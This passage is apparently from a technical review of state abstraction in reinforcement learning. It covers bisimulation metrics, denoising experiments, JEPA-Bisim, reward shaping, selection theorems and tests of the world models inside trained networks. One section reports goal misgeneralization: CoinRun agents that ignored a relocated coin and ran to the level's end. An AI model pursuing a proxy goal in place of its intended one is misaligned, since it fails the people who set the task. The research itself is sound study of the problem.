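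Luo and colleagues test five metric methods. All five use the on-policy metric or a relative of MICo, because the maximum over all actions is too hard to compute when actions are continuous. Their implementations also take rewards from a replay buffer that includes data from earlier policies. If one of these methods fails to remove noise, the failure is therefore weak evidence against bisimulation itself.

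### Testing whether the metric loss helps

Earlier studies mostly judged these methods by the agent's return, often while training with several other losses. Luo and colleagues compared five metric methods (DBC, DBC with a limit on vector length, MICo, RAP and SimSR) with two baselines, DeepMDP and soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC is a standard algorithm with no extra loss for the encoder. The tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which agents make simulated robots balance, swing or run.

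The experiments covered 370 combinations of task and noise. Of these, 200 appended random Gaussian numbers to the robot's state vector, and another 30 also mixed these numbers with the real ones through a random matrix. The other 140 used camera images with still pictures, videos or random pixels as backgrounds, and 56 of those tested the agent on backgrounds it had not trained on.

To measure what the encoder ignores, they introduced the denoising factor:

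DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

Pos is the average latent distance between two observations with the same task-relevant state and different noise. Neg is the average latent distance between two observations drawn independently from those the agent encounters. The factor is 1 if changing the noise never moves the latent state, and 0 if it moves the latent state as far as switching to an unrelated observation.

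The denoising factor gives a perturbation test a scale. In the earlier repainting example, movements of 0.1 and 6 against a typical distance of 10 give factors of 0.98 and 0.25. Unusually for such a test, the experimenters know exactly what is irrelevant, because they added the noise themselves. But as with other perturbation tests, an encoder that fails to represent the key can still score 1. The factor also can't show whether the encoder has merged the positions of a robot without a key, which bisimulation permits but a list of noise leaves out.

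SimSR had the best returns and denoising factors on most state-vector tasks, and RAP had the best returns on most image tasks. DBC was consistently the worst, while SAC and DeepMDP were strong. RAP's success is weak evidence for metric learning, because its published settings give the angle between latent vectors a weight of one millionth. Luo and colleagues remark that this almost disables the metric.

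The type of background noise also affected the results. Greyscale video, which earlier studies used to demonstrate robustness, was hardly more difficult for SAC and DeepMDP than a clean background. Random pixels were the hardest image background. On new backgrounds, all the methods generalized poorly from still pictures, and performance fell more with coloured videos than with greyscale ones.

A closer study of six state-vector tasks identified two better explanations for the gains. One is self-prediction, a loss that trains the encoder to produce latent states from which the dynamics model can predict the next latent state. SimSR includes this loss and performed much worse without it. The other explanation is layer normalization, which rescales each latent vector to a standard mean and variance and then applies a learned scale and shift. The returns below can range from 0 to 1,000.

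| Task | DeepMDP | DeepMDP, normalized | SimSR | DBC, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, balance | 929 | 995 | 1,000 | 944 |
| Finger, easy turn | 327 | 955 | 927 | 194 |
| Walker, run | 348 | 776 | 761 | 343 |
| Quadruped, run | 381 | 891 | 847 | 291 |
| Finger, hard turn | 168 | 926 | 885 | 96 |
| Hopper, hop | 31 | 195 | 234 | 6 |

With normalization, DeepMDP, which has no metric loss, performs about as well as SimSR. DBC adds a metric loss to DeepMDP's reward-prediction and self-prediction losses, but when both methods were normalized, DBC's return was lower than DeepMDP's on all six tasks.

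Returns and denoising factors still depend on both the encoder and the policy. For example, an agent that often revisits the same states under different noise can have an inflated denoising factor. Luo and colleagues therefore designed an isolated setting, in which one SAC agent collects the data and a separate encoder learns from them without influencing the agent. They can then train the separate encoder with any loss and compare the results fairly.

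Encoders trained only with a metric loss removed some noise, but those trained only with self-prediction removed more. Normalization increased the denoising factor substantially for self-prediction and only modestly for the metric methods. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally did not improve results. These results are for SAC agents that control simulated bodies, and Luo and colleagues leave discrete choices and other learning algorithms to future work.

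### Bisimulation without a metric loss

These results count against regression onto a metric, but self-prediction and reward prediction can produce a bisimulation when the predictions are exact. Suppose an encoder's latent state contains enough information to make such predictions, for every action, of the reward and the probability of each next latent state. Two observations with the same latent state then have the same reward for each action and the same probability of reaching each group of observations that share a latent state. These are the two conditions in the definition, so the encoder's groups form a bisimulation.

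The two predictions correspond to the two kinds of split in partition refinement. Predicting rewards separates the door with a key from the door without one, and self-prediction carries that distinction back to the starts. Luo and colleagues credit the term self-prediction to Ni and colleagues' 2024 paper on self-predictive reinforcement learning. They use that paper's minimalist algorithm, which has no reward-prediction loss, as the self-prediction-only condition in the isolated setting.

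The same reasoning applies to joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict the latent state of a future observation instead of its pixels. Many of them train without rewards. In a deterministic environment, if a JEPA also predicts some other quantity, and both predictions are exact, it has to give different latent states to any two observations from which the same actions eventually lead to different values of that quantity. If it predicts only the latent state, it can map every observation to the same vector and predict that vector perfectly.

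An encoder that merges nothing also satisfies both conditions, so exact prediction rules out harmful merges without requiring harmless ones. Self-prediction still removes fresh Gaussian noise, because the noise is unpredictable and keeping it in the latent state increases the prediction error. The colour of a corridor wall never changes and is trivial to predict, so self-prediction gives an encoder no reason to drop it. All six tasks in the isolated setting used Gaussian noise, which favours self-prediction, so they do not show whether a metric loss would help with a static background.

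*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* addresses both problems with a method called VIBES, which trains two predictors of the next latent state. One receives only the current latent state and the action, while the other, called the adversary, receives the whole history of observations and actions. If the adversary predicts better, the current latent state is missing information that helps predict the next one, and training adjusts the encoder to reduce the gap. The objective also trains the latent state to predict rewards.

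The paper proves that when an encoder can satisfy both requirements exactly, the best solutions group histories into a bisimulation. The theorem does not guarantee that these solutions drop distractors. VIBES instead encourages encoders to drop them by limiting capacity. Each latent vector has a fixed length and a little added noise, so it cannot hold every detail. The noise also prevents any encoder from satisfying the requirements exactly, so VIBES can only approach the ideal case that the theorem describes.

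On six control tasks with moving backgrounds, changing body colours and a shifting camera, VIBES had an average return of 701 after 500,000 steps. HRSSM, also based on bisimulation, was next with 599, and DBC had 68. The test backgrounds were new to the agents. Without the adversary, VIBES scored 606, and a version that reconstructed pixels instead scored 417.

VIBES had its largest lead in Reacher, where an arm has to touch a randomly placed target. It scored 930 with the adversary and 925 without it, against 598 for the best earlier method. Predicting the reward requires the target's position, but the arm cannot move the target, so an encoder that keeps only what the agent controls could lose it, just as it could lose a traffic light. The paper suggests this is why other methods struggled.

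The experimenters used two robot-arm tasks with photographs of real rooms as backgrounds. For each frame, they found the five nearest neighbours in latent space, excluding frames from the same episode, and counted how many showed the same room. With 88 rooms, about 1.1% would match by chance.

| Task | VIBES | DreamerV3, which reconstructs pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 8.0% | 40.9% |
| Turn a tap | 5.6% | 41.0% |

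VIBES therefore organizes its latent states much less by background, though some dependence remains. DreamerV3, which used about three times as many parameters, had somewhat higher returns on both tasks (607 against 562 and 851 against 757), but neither difference was statistically significant. A planner can evidently do well even when its latent space groups frames by room.

The nearest neighbours in Reacher are more informative about bisimulation as a criterion. In some, the arm and target were arranged as in the original frame but rotated together about the centre. The same actions bring the same rewards, so merging them is correct, but a person listing visual nuisances could easily miss this case. However, the evidence is a handful of example frames, and close neighbours may still differ in ways that affect the network.

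### A comparison with domain randomization

*JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) compares a bisimulation-inspired encoder with training on a list of visual changes. It starts from DINO-WM, a planner that uses DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on a large collection of images. DINOv2 divides a picture into 196 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. DINO-WM leaves this network unchanged, learns to predict its outputs, and searches for actions whose predicted result resembles a picture of the goal.

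JEPA-Bisim adds an encoder that reduces each patch to 32 numbers, and plans in this smaller space. It trains the encoder and dynamics model to predict the next latent state, and adds a metric loss without the reward difference:

( ‖w₁ − w₂‖ − γ‖w₁′ − w₂′‖ )²

Here w₁ and w₂ are latent states from two recorded moments, and w₁′ and w₂′ are the latent states predicted to follow them. The experimenters also trained a version of DINO-WM with domain randomization, changing the background in 40% of its training data.

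In PointMaze, the planner must push a ball through a maze. Toso and colleagues tested each method on 50 pairs of start and goal positions per condition. The table gives the success rate with the original background, then the percentage by which it fell under each change. A negative number means success rose.

| Condition | DINO-WM | With domain randomization | JEPA-Bisim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original background, success | 80% | 82% | 78% |
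| Slight colour change | 10.0% | 0.0% | −2.6% |
| Colour gradient | 25.0% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Large colour change | 30.0% | 17.1% | −10.3% |
| Large colour gradient | 40.0% | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| Moving dots | 2.5% | 0.0% | −5.1% |
| Mean fall over the five changes | 21.5% | 7.8% | −3.1% |

Domain randomization worked well for changes like those in its training data and less well for stronger ones, as one would expect of a method that relies on a list of changes. The percentages make the differences between the methods look larger than they are. The −10.3%, for example, represents four extra successes out of 50. Across the 250 trials with changed backgrounds, JEPA-Bisim reached the goal in 201, domain randomization in 189 and plain DINO-WM in 157. JEPA-Bisim's advantage over plain DINO-WM is much clearer than its lead of 12 over domain randomization, which could easily be chance, and the table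 gives no spread across training runs.

The PushT experiment, in which the planner pushes a T-shaped block into position, has no comparison with domain randomization. With the original background, JEPA-Bisim succeeded in 36% of trials and DINO-WM in 48%. Changing the background reduced JEPA-Bisim's success rate by an average of 7.8%, to about 33%, and DINO-WM's by 47.6%, to about 25%. According to the main text, this was a test with scarce data, using 1,000 training samples, but an appendix gives the number as 18,500.

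### The metric without rewards

Toso and colleagues argue that JEPA-Bisim can do without rewards because transitions alone define a meaningful equivalence. A short calculation that is not in their paper contradicts this. Without the reward term, the on-policy metric becomes

d(s, t) = γ × W(P^π(· | s), P^π(· | t))

Let D be the largest distance between any two states, and assume it is finite. The Wasserstein distance W is a weighted average of distances between states, so it is at most D. Every distance is therefore at most γD, including the largest, so D ≤ γD. Since γ is less than 1, D must be 0.

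The metric is therefore zero between every pair of states, in any environment. In the corridor, it does not distinguish the start from the door, or a robot with a key from one without. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong's bound gives the same result, because the largest difference in reward is 0. Liang and colleagues state this result explicitly for environments where every reward is zero.

One could avoid this result by measuring W with a fixed distance, such as the distance between DINOv2's outputs. States with different backgrounds would then lead to destinations that count as different, and the metric would preserve the background. The proof in the appendix to *JEPA-Bisim* instead measures W with the metric itself, so the calculation applies.

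That proof concerns a guarantee that if the encoder reproduces the metric to within an error ε, the difference in planning cost between two states is at most a multiple of their distance. Its last step assumes that ε is no larger than that distance. The distance is always 0, so ε must be 0 too, and the guarantee holds only for an encoder that sends every picture, including those of the start and the goal, to the same vector.

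Toso and colleagues know that an encoder with a constant latent state minimizes their metric loss, and they treat this as a training problem that a regularizer can fix. The calculation shows that this encoder is the exact solution they are trying to approximate. It also minimizes the dynamics loss, because a constant latent state is perfectly predictable. Only the variance regularizer, which penalizes latent states that vary too little across a batch, forces the encoder to keep any distinctions. The dynamics loss then favours distinctions that the model can predict.

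The metric loss penalises features that stay constant, whether or not they are useful. Two situations that differ by a constant amount δ add (δ − 0.9δ)² = 0.01δ² to the loss when γ is 0.9. Suppose opening the corridor door brought a reward without ending the episode. The key and the wall colour would then both stay constant and never affect where the robot goes. Only the reward would distinguish them, and this loss leaves it out.

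JEPA-Bisim's robustness to backgrounds must therefore have another source, plausibly the variance regularizer. Toso and colleagues noticed that the direction in which DINOv2's outputs vary most mainly reflects the background. They designed their regularizer to require variation only in the other directions of the latent space, so the encoder can drop the main one. Their plots of three states under three backgrounds fit this explanation. After 50 epochs with a standard regularizer, the latent states still separated by background. After 40 more with the modified one, they clustered much better by state, though the extra training may also have contributed.

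Choosing this direction resembles adding an entry to a list of irrelevant changes, because a person looked at the features and judged which were background. The backgrounds also changed only at test time, so the metric loss never compared the same state against two backgrounds during training. A run with the same encoder and regularizer but without the metric loss would show how much that loss contributes.

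Toso and colleagues also report that a reward predictor trained only for diagnosis soon had almost no error, and they take this as support for leaving rewards out. But an easily predicted reward can still be the only thing that separates two states. In the corridor, a network could quickly learn that "forward" gives a reward of 1 at the door with a key, and every nonzero distance in the metric depends on that reward.

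Avoiding a fixed reward makes sense here, because the planner receives its goal only when someone shows it a picture. To keep the bisimulation metric from being zero everywhere, another quantity would have to replace the reward, such as the distance to each goal the planner might receive. The choice of possible goals would then determine which situations the planner could treat as the same.

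## How the range of tasks fixes the distinctions

Bisimulation uses a reward function instead of a list of irrelevant changes, so the interpreter has to know the planner's task. For a planner trained on an Atari game, the reward is in the game's code. A planner that learned from many tasks, or that takes its goal from a picture, may have no single reward function to look up. If the interpreter guesses the reward wrong, the classes can be wrong too.

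### One corridor, two tasks

If the exit now gives a reward only when the wall is blue, a robot with a key can still open a white door and end the episode, but it gets no reward. Partition refinement first separates the blue door with the key from the other eight states, then the blue start with the key from the remaining seven. Those seven never lead to a reward, so the process stops with classes of sizes 1, 1 and 7. The original task also gave three classes, but of sizes 2, 2 and 5.

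Repainting a white wall blue used to leave every state in its class. Now, when the robot is at the door with a key, repainting raises the value from 0 to 1. Someone working from a list of harmless changes would have to notice this and remove "repaint the wall", just as they would have to remove rotation when orientation matters. But removing it would also separate states that differ only in colour when the robot has no key, even though colour still makes no difference there. The new classes keep those states together.

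Suppose the planner serves both tasks, and its encoder gets no information about which one is coming. The encoder has to keep two states apart if either task requires it, which gives five classes. In each column of this table, states with the same letter share a class.

| States | Any exit pays | Only a blue exit pays | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue door with key | A | A | A |
| White door with key | A | C | B |
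| Blue start with key | B | B | C |
| White start with key | B | C | D |
| No key, or ended (five states) | C | C | E |

An encoder that receives the task along with the picture needs to represent fewer distinctions, because it can use the three classes for that task. Before counting classes, an interpreter should therefore check whether the planner receives its task before or after it forms the latent state.

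In the corridor, overlapping the two separate partitions gives the joint one, as it does whenever every action has a single outcome. When outcomes are random, the joint partition can be finer than this overlap. Suppose an action from state s leads with equal probability to a state where both tasks give a reward or to one where neither does. From state t, the same action leads with equal probability to a state where only the first task gives a reward or to one where only the second does. Each task taken alone gives a reward with probability one half from either state, so its partition merges s and t, but a planner that has to predict both rewards together must separate them.

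Adding tasks can split classes but never merge them, just as adding policies gives a value-equivalent model more equations to satisfy. A third task that rewarded staying at the start would separate the positions of a robot without a key. With nine tasks, each giving reward in a different state, the encoder could not merge any states, which is what Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider require of every faithful model.

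### The same behaviour from different rewards

If the reward isn't written down anywhere, the obvious thing to try is to infer it from what the planner does. A result about reward design shows why this can fail. Engineers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, for example for getting closer to a goal, and a badly chosen extra can change which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that one kind of extra is always safe. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, with 0 for the ended state. Then add the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

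r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any run from a starting state s₀, the extras add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every later potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. All policies lose the same amount from the same start, so whichever was best before is still best. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) relates this to conservative fields in physics, such as gravity, where the energy needed to climb a hill depends on the heights of the two ends and not on the path.

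If every white-wall state in the original corridor has a potential of 1 and every other state has a potential of 0, rewards in blue corridors do not change. In white corridors, each step that keeps the robot in the corridor now gives a reward of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and opening the door gives a reward of 1 − 1 = 0.

| White-wall state | "Forward" pays | "Stay" pays | Value | Value before shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
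| Door with key | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Start with key | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| No key, either position | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1 | 0 |

Each value is 1 lower than before. At the white door with a key, "forward" is still worth 0.1 more than "stay", as it is at the blue door. But each white state now has a different reward from its blue counterpart, so the partition grows from three classes to six. Four classes contain one state each: the door with a key and the start with a key, in each colour. The fifth contains the two white states without a key, and the sixth contains their blue counterparts and the ended state. Under the bisimulation metric, repainting the wall now moves any state a distance of 1, which is how far the door with a key was from the no-reward class in the original corridor.

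A planner trained on the shaped reward and one trained on the original could behave identically, even though predicting the shaped reward takes six classes and predicting the original takes three. Observed behaviour therefore does not determine the partition.

Watching the planner learn may not help either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives only the original rewards but has the potential added to its initial action values. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad category of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable.

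Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, conversely, any other change to the reward except multiplying all rewards by a positive number can make the wrong policy optimal in some environment. In a single environment, however, many other changes are harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly how precisely different kinds of evidence can determine a reward function, even with unlimited data. Knowing every optimal policy is not enough to distinguish between reward functions that make the same actions optimal. In the corridor, "stay" at the door with a key could have a reward of −5 beside a blue wall and −7 beside a white one. "Forward" would still be best at both doors, but the doors would no longer be bisimilar.

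A planner that sometimes takes inferior actions reveals more about its rewards. Skalse and colleagues consider one that chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × advantage), where the advantage is the action's value minus the value of the best action, and β sets how strongly the planner favours better actions. An observer could then tell from the frequency of "stay" whether its penalty is 5 or 7, but would still learn nothing about shaping, which lowers the values of all the actions in a state equally and so leaves the advantages unchanged.

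One way to avoid the problem is to group states by their advantages. This gives three classes in the corridor, with or without the potential, because "stay" has an advantage of −0.1 at the door with a key, −0.09 at the start with a key, and 0 everywhere else. The criterion is sensible for a planner that only ranks actions, but too coarse for one that predicts rewards, because it merges all the states that shaping separates.

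Skalse and colleagues suggest that evidence from several environments could reduce the ambiguity. Whether it does depends on whether the extra reward is attached to the state and action or to the transition. Suppose "stay" now turns a white wall blue, and consider a robot without a key at a white door. If every action in its present state adds a reward of −0.1, wherever the action leads, the robot should stay, because it then receives the −0.1 only once. Under the original reward it has no preference, so its behaviour now distinguishes the two rewards. But if the extra reward follows the shaping formula for each transition, turning the wall blue adds −1 immediately, the same total as remaining beside a white wall for ever, and the robot again has no preference. As Jenner and colleagues note, potential shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are.

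### Reading the reward from inside the planner

An interpreter with access to the network can look at more than behaviour. Many planners have separate outputs, called heads, that predict reward and value. Skalse and colleagues prove that the value of every action in every state, together with the transition probabilities and the discount factor, determines the expected reward for each action. The calculation is the one-step backup in reverse:

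r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (the expected value of the next state)

At the white start with a key, "forward" has value −0.1 under the shaped reward and leads to a state with value 0, so its reward is −0.1. Under the original reward it has value 0.9 and leads to a state with value 1, so its reward is 0. The potential can therefore be inferred from an accurate value head, but not from behaviour.

MuZero's value head is less informative because it gives one number for each state instead of one for each action. These values determine only the average reward under the policy being valued. If the policy always goes forward, the reward for staying could be anything. In principle, the reward head could supply the missing rewards, since an interpreter can give it any action, but MuZero trains that head only along action sequences it has played.

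If each value estimate can be off by e, the calculated reward can be off by e + 0.9e, so errors of about 0.053 in the values could hide the 0.1 penalty for a step in a white corridor. This is another reason to use the metric instead of exact equivalence.

A more basic difficulty is that both heads take the latent state as input. Suppose the encoder has dropped the key, and half of all robots have one. The reward head can then do no better than predict 0.5 for "forward" at any door. Classes built from those predictions would merge the doors with and without a key, and the encoder would match them exactly. Comparing an encoder with its own reward head can therefore reveal distinctions the head doesn't use, but not distinctions the task requires and the encoder has lost. To find those, the interpreter needs the environment's reward. When both the reward head and the environment's reward are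 available, it is worth building a set of classes from each, because the planner's model of its task is wrong wherever the two sets disagree.

### What competence requires

Another approach is to infer what a planner must know from its success. Selection theorems do this by deriving facts about an agent's internals from its performance on a specified range of tasks. Three recent papers prove selection theorems, which differ in whether the information must be in the agent's behaviour as a whole or in its memory at a particular moment.

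Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that receive a goal and choose actions to achieve it. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent observes the state fully and can get from any state to any other. The agent is competent if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An interpreter can then estimate any transition probability P from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

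√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses the agent's choices to estimate how often an action succeeds. The interpreter asks the agent to try the action n times and either succeed at most r times or succeed more than r times. The agent's behaviour shows which of the two it is pursuing. When r is 0, it should nearly always pursue "more than r", and when r is n, it has to pursue "at most r". As r increases, a perfect agent switches near the median number of successes. If an action works 99% of the time and the agent tries it 100 times, the switch comes at around r = 99.

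The bound allows an agent to be ignorant of rare events. If an agent achieves only half the best possible success rate on goals of depth 101, its policy determines a probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. For an event with a probability of 0.01, such as slipping on the corridor floor, the error can be as large as 0.02, so an agent that ignored slipping altogether would satisfy the bound. Richens and colleagues also prove that when agents pursue only goals one step away, their policies determine nothing about the transition probabilities.

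The experiments tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The recovered probabilities still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The corridor world does not meet the theorem's conditions, because a robot in it can never return to the start or repaint a wall. In a larger world where it could, "reach a white door" would be among the goals, so under the theorem the agent would have to know about colour. The theorem establishes that information about the environment is recoverable from the policy. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that this does not show that the agent uses a world model to plan. It also does not show that the latent state for any one picture contains the information, because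 a network can hold transition probabilities in its weights.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxes these conditions. The agent may choose at random, it need only do well on average over a range of tests, and it may not see the whole state. Each test is a bet: given the history so far and a fixed sequence of actions, will a certain observation follow? Let m be the distance of the true probability from one half, and w the probability that the agent makes the worse bet. The agent's regret, meaning the fraction of the best possible success rate that it loses, is

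w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

If the event has a probability of 0.9, m is 0.4 and the regret is about 0.89w. An agent with a regret of 0.05 on this bet therefore makes the wrong choice less than 6% of the time. When the odds are close to even, low regret hardly constrains which bet the agent chooses.

The theorem about memory follows from this. When the robot with the closed compartment reaches the door, only memory can distinguish a history with a key from one without. The robot bets on whether going forward will end the episode. If its memory is the same after both histories, it bets "yes" with the same probability q in each. Its regret is 1 − q when it has the key and q when it does not, which averages one half whatever q is. If only one test in ten is about the door, the average over all tests could be as low as 0.05. A robot whose average regret is lower than that must record in memory whether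 it has the key. This conclusion is about the robot's internal state, and it weakens as tests of the distinction become rarer. If no test depends on the key, the robot can achieve low regret without remembering it.

Bets at even odds show which outcome the agent considers more likely, but not by how much, because probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 lead to the same bet. So Nayebi also has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known chances of winning. With K evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the mean squared error of the recovered probability is at most 1/(4K²), so ten lotteries give a root-mean-square error of at most 0.05.

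In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) require competent action instead of correct bets. Their agent is in one of several versions of an environment and isn't told which. Suppose two versions share a state that every nearly optimal policy is likely to pass through, and for some goal, no action there is good in both. An agent that is close enough to optimal in both versions must have a different distribution of memory states in each when it reaches that shared state.

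The proof uses the fact that a near-optimal agent almost always picks a good action for the version it is in. Let F be the probability that the agent picks an action suited to the first version, given its memory and goal. F averages close to 1 in the first version and close to 0 in the second. Since F depends only on the memory once the goal is fixed, the distributions of memory in the two versions must differ at least as much as those averages do.

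In the closed compartment, "forward" is optimal at the door with or without a key, so this theorem does not require the robot to remember the key. Nayebi's theorem does, if the tests include the bet on the door. If every episode led to the door and bumping into a locked one carried a penalty, the best action would depend on whether the robot had the key, and acting well could require remembering it even without the bet.

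Yamin and colleagues illustrate their result with ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork. The goal is at the top or the bottom, and in half the episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped without notice. An agent without memory reached the correct end in 19% of episodes, compared with 75% to 88% for agents with memory and 100% for a memoryless agent that was told whether the controls were swapped. Guessing a branch and sticking to it would succeed 50% of the time, so the 19% partly reflects poor learning, and the comparison overstates the benefit of memory here.

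They then trained linear probes to read the hidden setting from each agent's internal state at the fork. On the first visit, accuracy was 48% for all the agents. On later visits, after the agent had tried an arm and come back, it was 97% to 100% for the agents with memory and 50% for the one without. The first result was unavoidable because nothing in the corridor reveals the setting. For the same reason, no agent can be close enough to optimal in both versions for the theorem to apply at that moment, so the later visits illustrate the idea but don't test the theorem's bound.

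A second theorem in the paper shows that if an agent's memory is sufficient to predict the values of goals that test what happens one step ahead, a decoder can approximately recover the local transition probabilities from that memory. In ForkWorld, decoders that predicted the next position from the memory of recurrent agents, which carry an internal state from step to step, were wrong at the fork 17% and 28% of the time, compared with 46% and 48% for always predicting the most common outcome. The theorem assumes a sufficient memory, so an interpreter can use it to infer what else such a memory contains, but not to conclude that competence produces one.

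The theorems in all three papers limit which distinctions a competent agent can lose, but not which it can keep. An agent that stored every picture it had ever seen, including the wall colours, would satisfy all the theorems. Nayebi proves that two agents with vanishing regret on the same tests must group histories in the same way, but only by assuming that neither makes distinctions the tests don't require. For bisimulation, whether that assumption holds is half of what an interpreter wants to find out. As with exact self-prediction, competence can rule out harmful merges, but harmless ones must have another cause, such as limited capacity or the way training happens to go.

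### Features that always occur together

The range of tasks includes the situations in which the planner meets them. In the earlier training data, a key always goes with a blue wall and no key with a white one, so only five of the nine states occur. An encoder that keeps position and key and one that keeps position and colour sort those five states the same way, predict every reward equally well and have the same training loss. They differ only in the four missing states. At a white door with a key, the first encoder leads to a prediction of 1 and the second to 0.

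The full MDP shows that the first prediction is correct, but it can't show which encoder resulted from training, because no reward in training depended on the difference. Selection theorems don't identify the encoder either, because Nayebi's conclusions about memory hold only for the histories that the tests cover.

Experiments with the video game CoinRun show a trained agent choosing the wrong feature. The agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end. The reward function was the same throughout. An interpreter who applied bisimulation to the whole game would expect the coin's position to matter, and for this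 agent's choices it mostly didn't. (The agent may still have represented the coin, since behaviour shows only what it used.)

Counting coins alone would have obscured this. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 such levels still got the coin in 59.13% of levels with randomly placed coins. It picked up coins that lay on its way and ran past others. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of levels, and the paper suggests that the trained agent's small lead may come from being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

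More varied training reduces the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained agents with the coin placed at random in different proportions of levels. Agents ran past the coin to the end less often when more of their training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that the variation need not cover the whole level. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere in it.

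A few exceptions may not be enough to get a network to use the key instead of colour. Suppose half the robots have a key, 2% of those are in white corridors, and every robot without a key is in a white corridor, as before. Predicting the reward for "forward" at the door without either cue gives a mean squared error of 0.25. Using only the colour reduces this to about 0.01, and using the key reduces it to 0. Colour alone therefore removes 96% of the error, so a network that detects colour more easily would reduce its error only slightly by switching to the key.

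Here the interpreter learns more from a perturbation than from the partition. Painting the wall white behind a robot with a key produces a state absent from training, and the prediction for that state shows which feature the planner relies on. The full MDP still helps in choosing that test, because it shows which of the absent states would expose a planner that had learned the wrong feature.

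## Do trained planners merge equivalent states?

A network can fail to match a partition of states in two ways. It can treat equivalent states differently, which a compression test detects, or it can treat states that aren't equivalent as the same, which a distinction test detects. A good result on one test means little without the other.

### Comparing continuations

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents two such tests for sequence models, networks that learn to predict the next item, or token, in a sequence. The tests assume that a finite automaton determines which tokens are legal at each point. Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. This is Myhill-Nerode equivalence, which doesn't depend on rewards. The tests use only the network's outputs. A model "accepts" a continuation if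 it assigns each of the continuation's tokens more than a minimum probability, set at 1% in the main experiment.

The tests use the boundary between two states, which is the set of continuations that are legal from one state and illegal from the other, but legal from both once the last token is removed. For example, suppose no move is legal in the corridor world once the episode has ended, and compare two robots at the start, one with a key and one without. Both can go forward or stay, so testing only the next move can't tell them apart. But going forward twice ends the episode for the robot with the key, so any third move is legal only for the other robot, and "forward, forward, stay" is on the boundary.

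Boundary recall is the fraction of the true boundary that the model also accepts after one history and rejects after the other. Boundary precision is the fraction of the model's boundary that actually separates the two states. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that the episode ends as soon as a robot with a key reaches the door. It rejects "forward, forward, stay" for that robot and accepts it for the robot without a key. It also gets every other sequence on the true boundary right, so its recall is 1. But its own boundary consists of sequences such as "forward, stay", which are legal for both robots, so its precision is 0.

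In the compression test, the two histories lead to the same state, as when one reaches the door directly and the other reaches it after waiting a step. The true boundary is then empty, so anything on the model's boundary is an error. By the formula, the pair scores 1 if the model's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise. This is strict, because a single continuation with a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after the other is enough for a score of 0.

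Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect-4 to show why checking single tokens is not enough. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A model that gives every column a probability of one seventh, whatever has happened so far, contains no information about the board. On a board with 1,000 rows, it still predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full. Its boundary recall is 0 for every pair of different states. A sequence of four moves can separate one pair of boards in the paper, but about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves do not.

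### Taxi routes in Manhattan

The main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides, generated routes between them, and trained transformers to predict the next direction, such as "north". A state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states. One training set contained shortest routes, a second contained shortest routes computed after randomly changing the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third contained random walks.

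| Training routes | Intersection read by a linear probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In all three models, almost 100% of the top predictions for the next turn were legal. The model trained on shortest routes also found the shortest path for 97% of new start-destination pairs. On their own, these results and the probe would suggest that the networks had learned the map.

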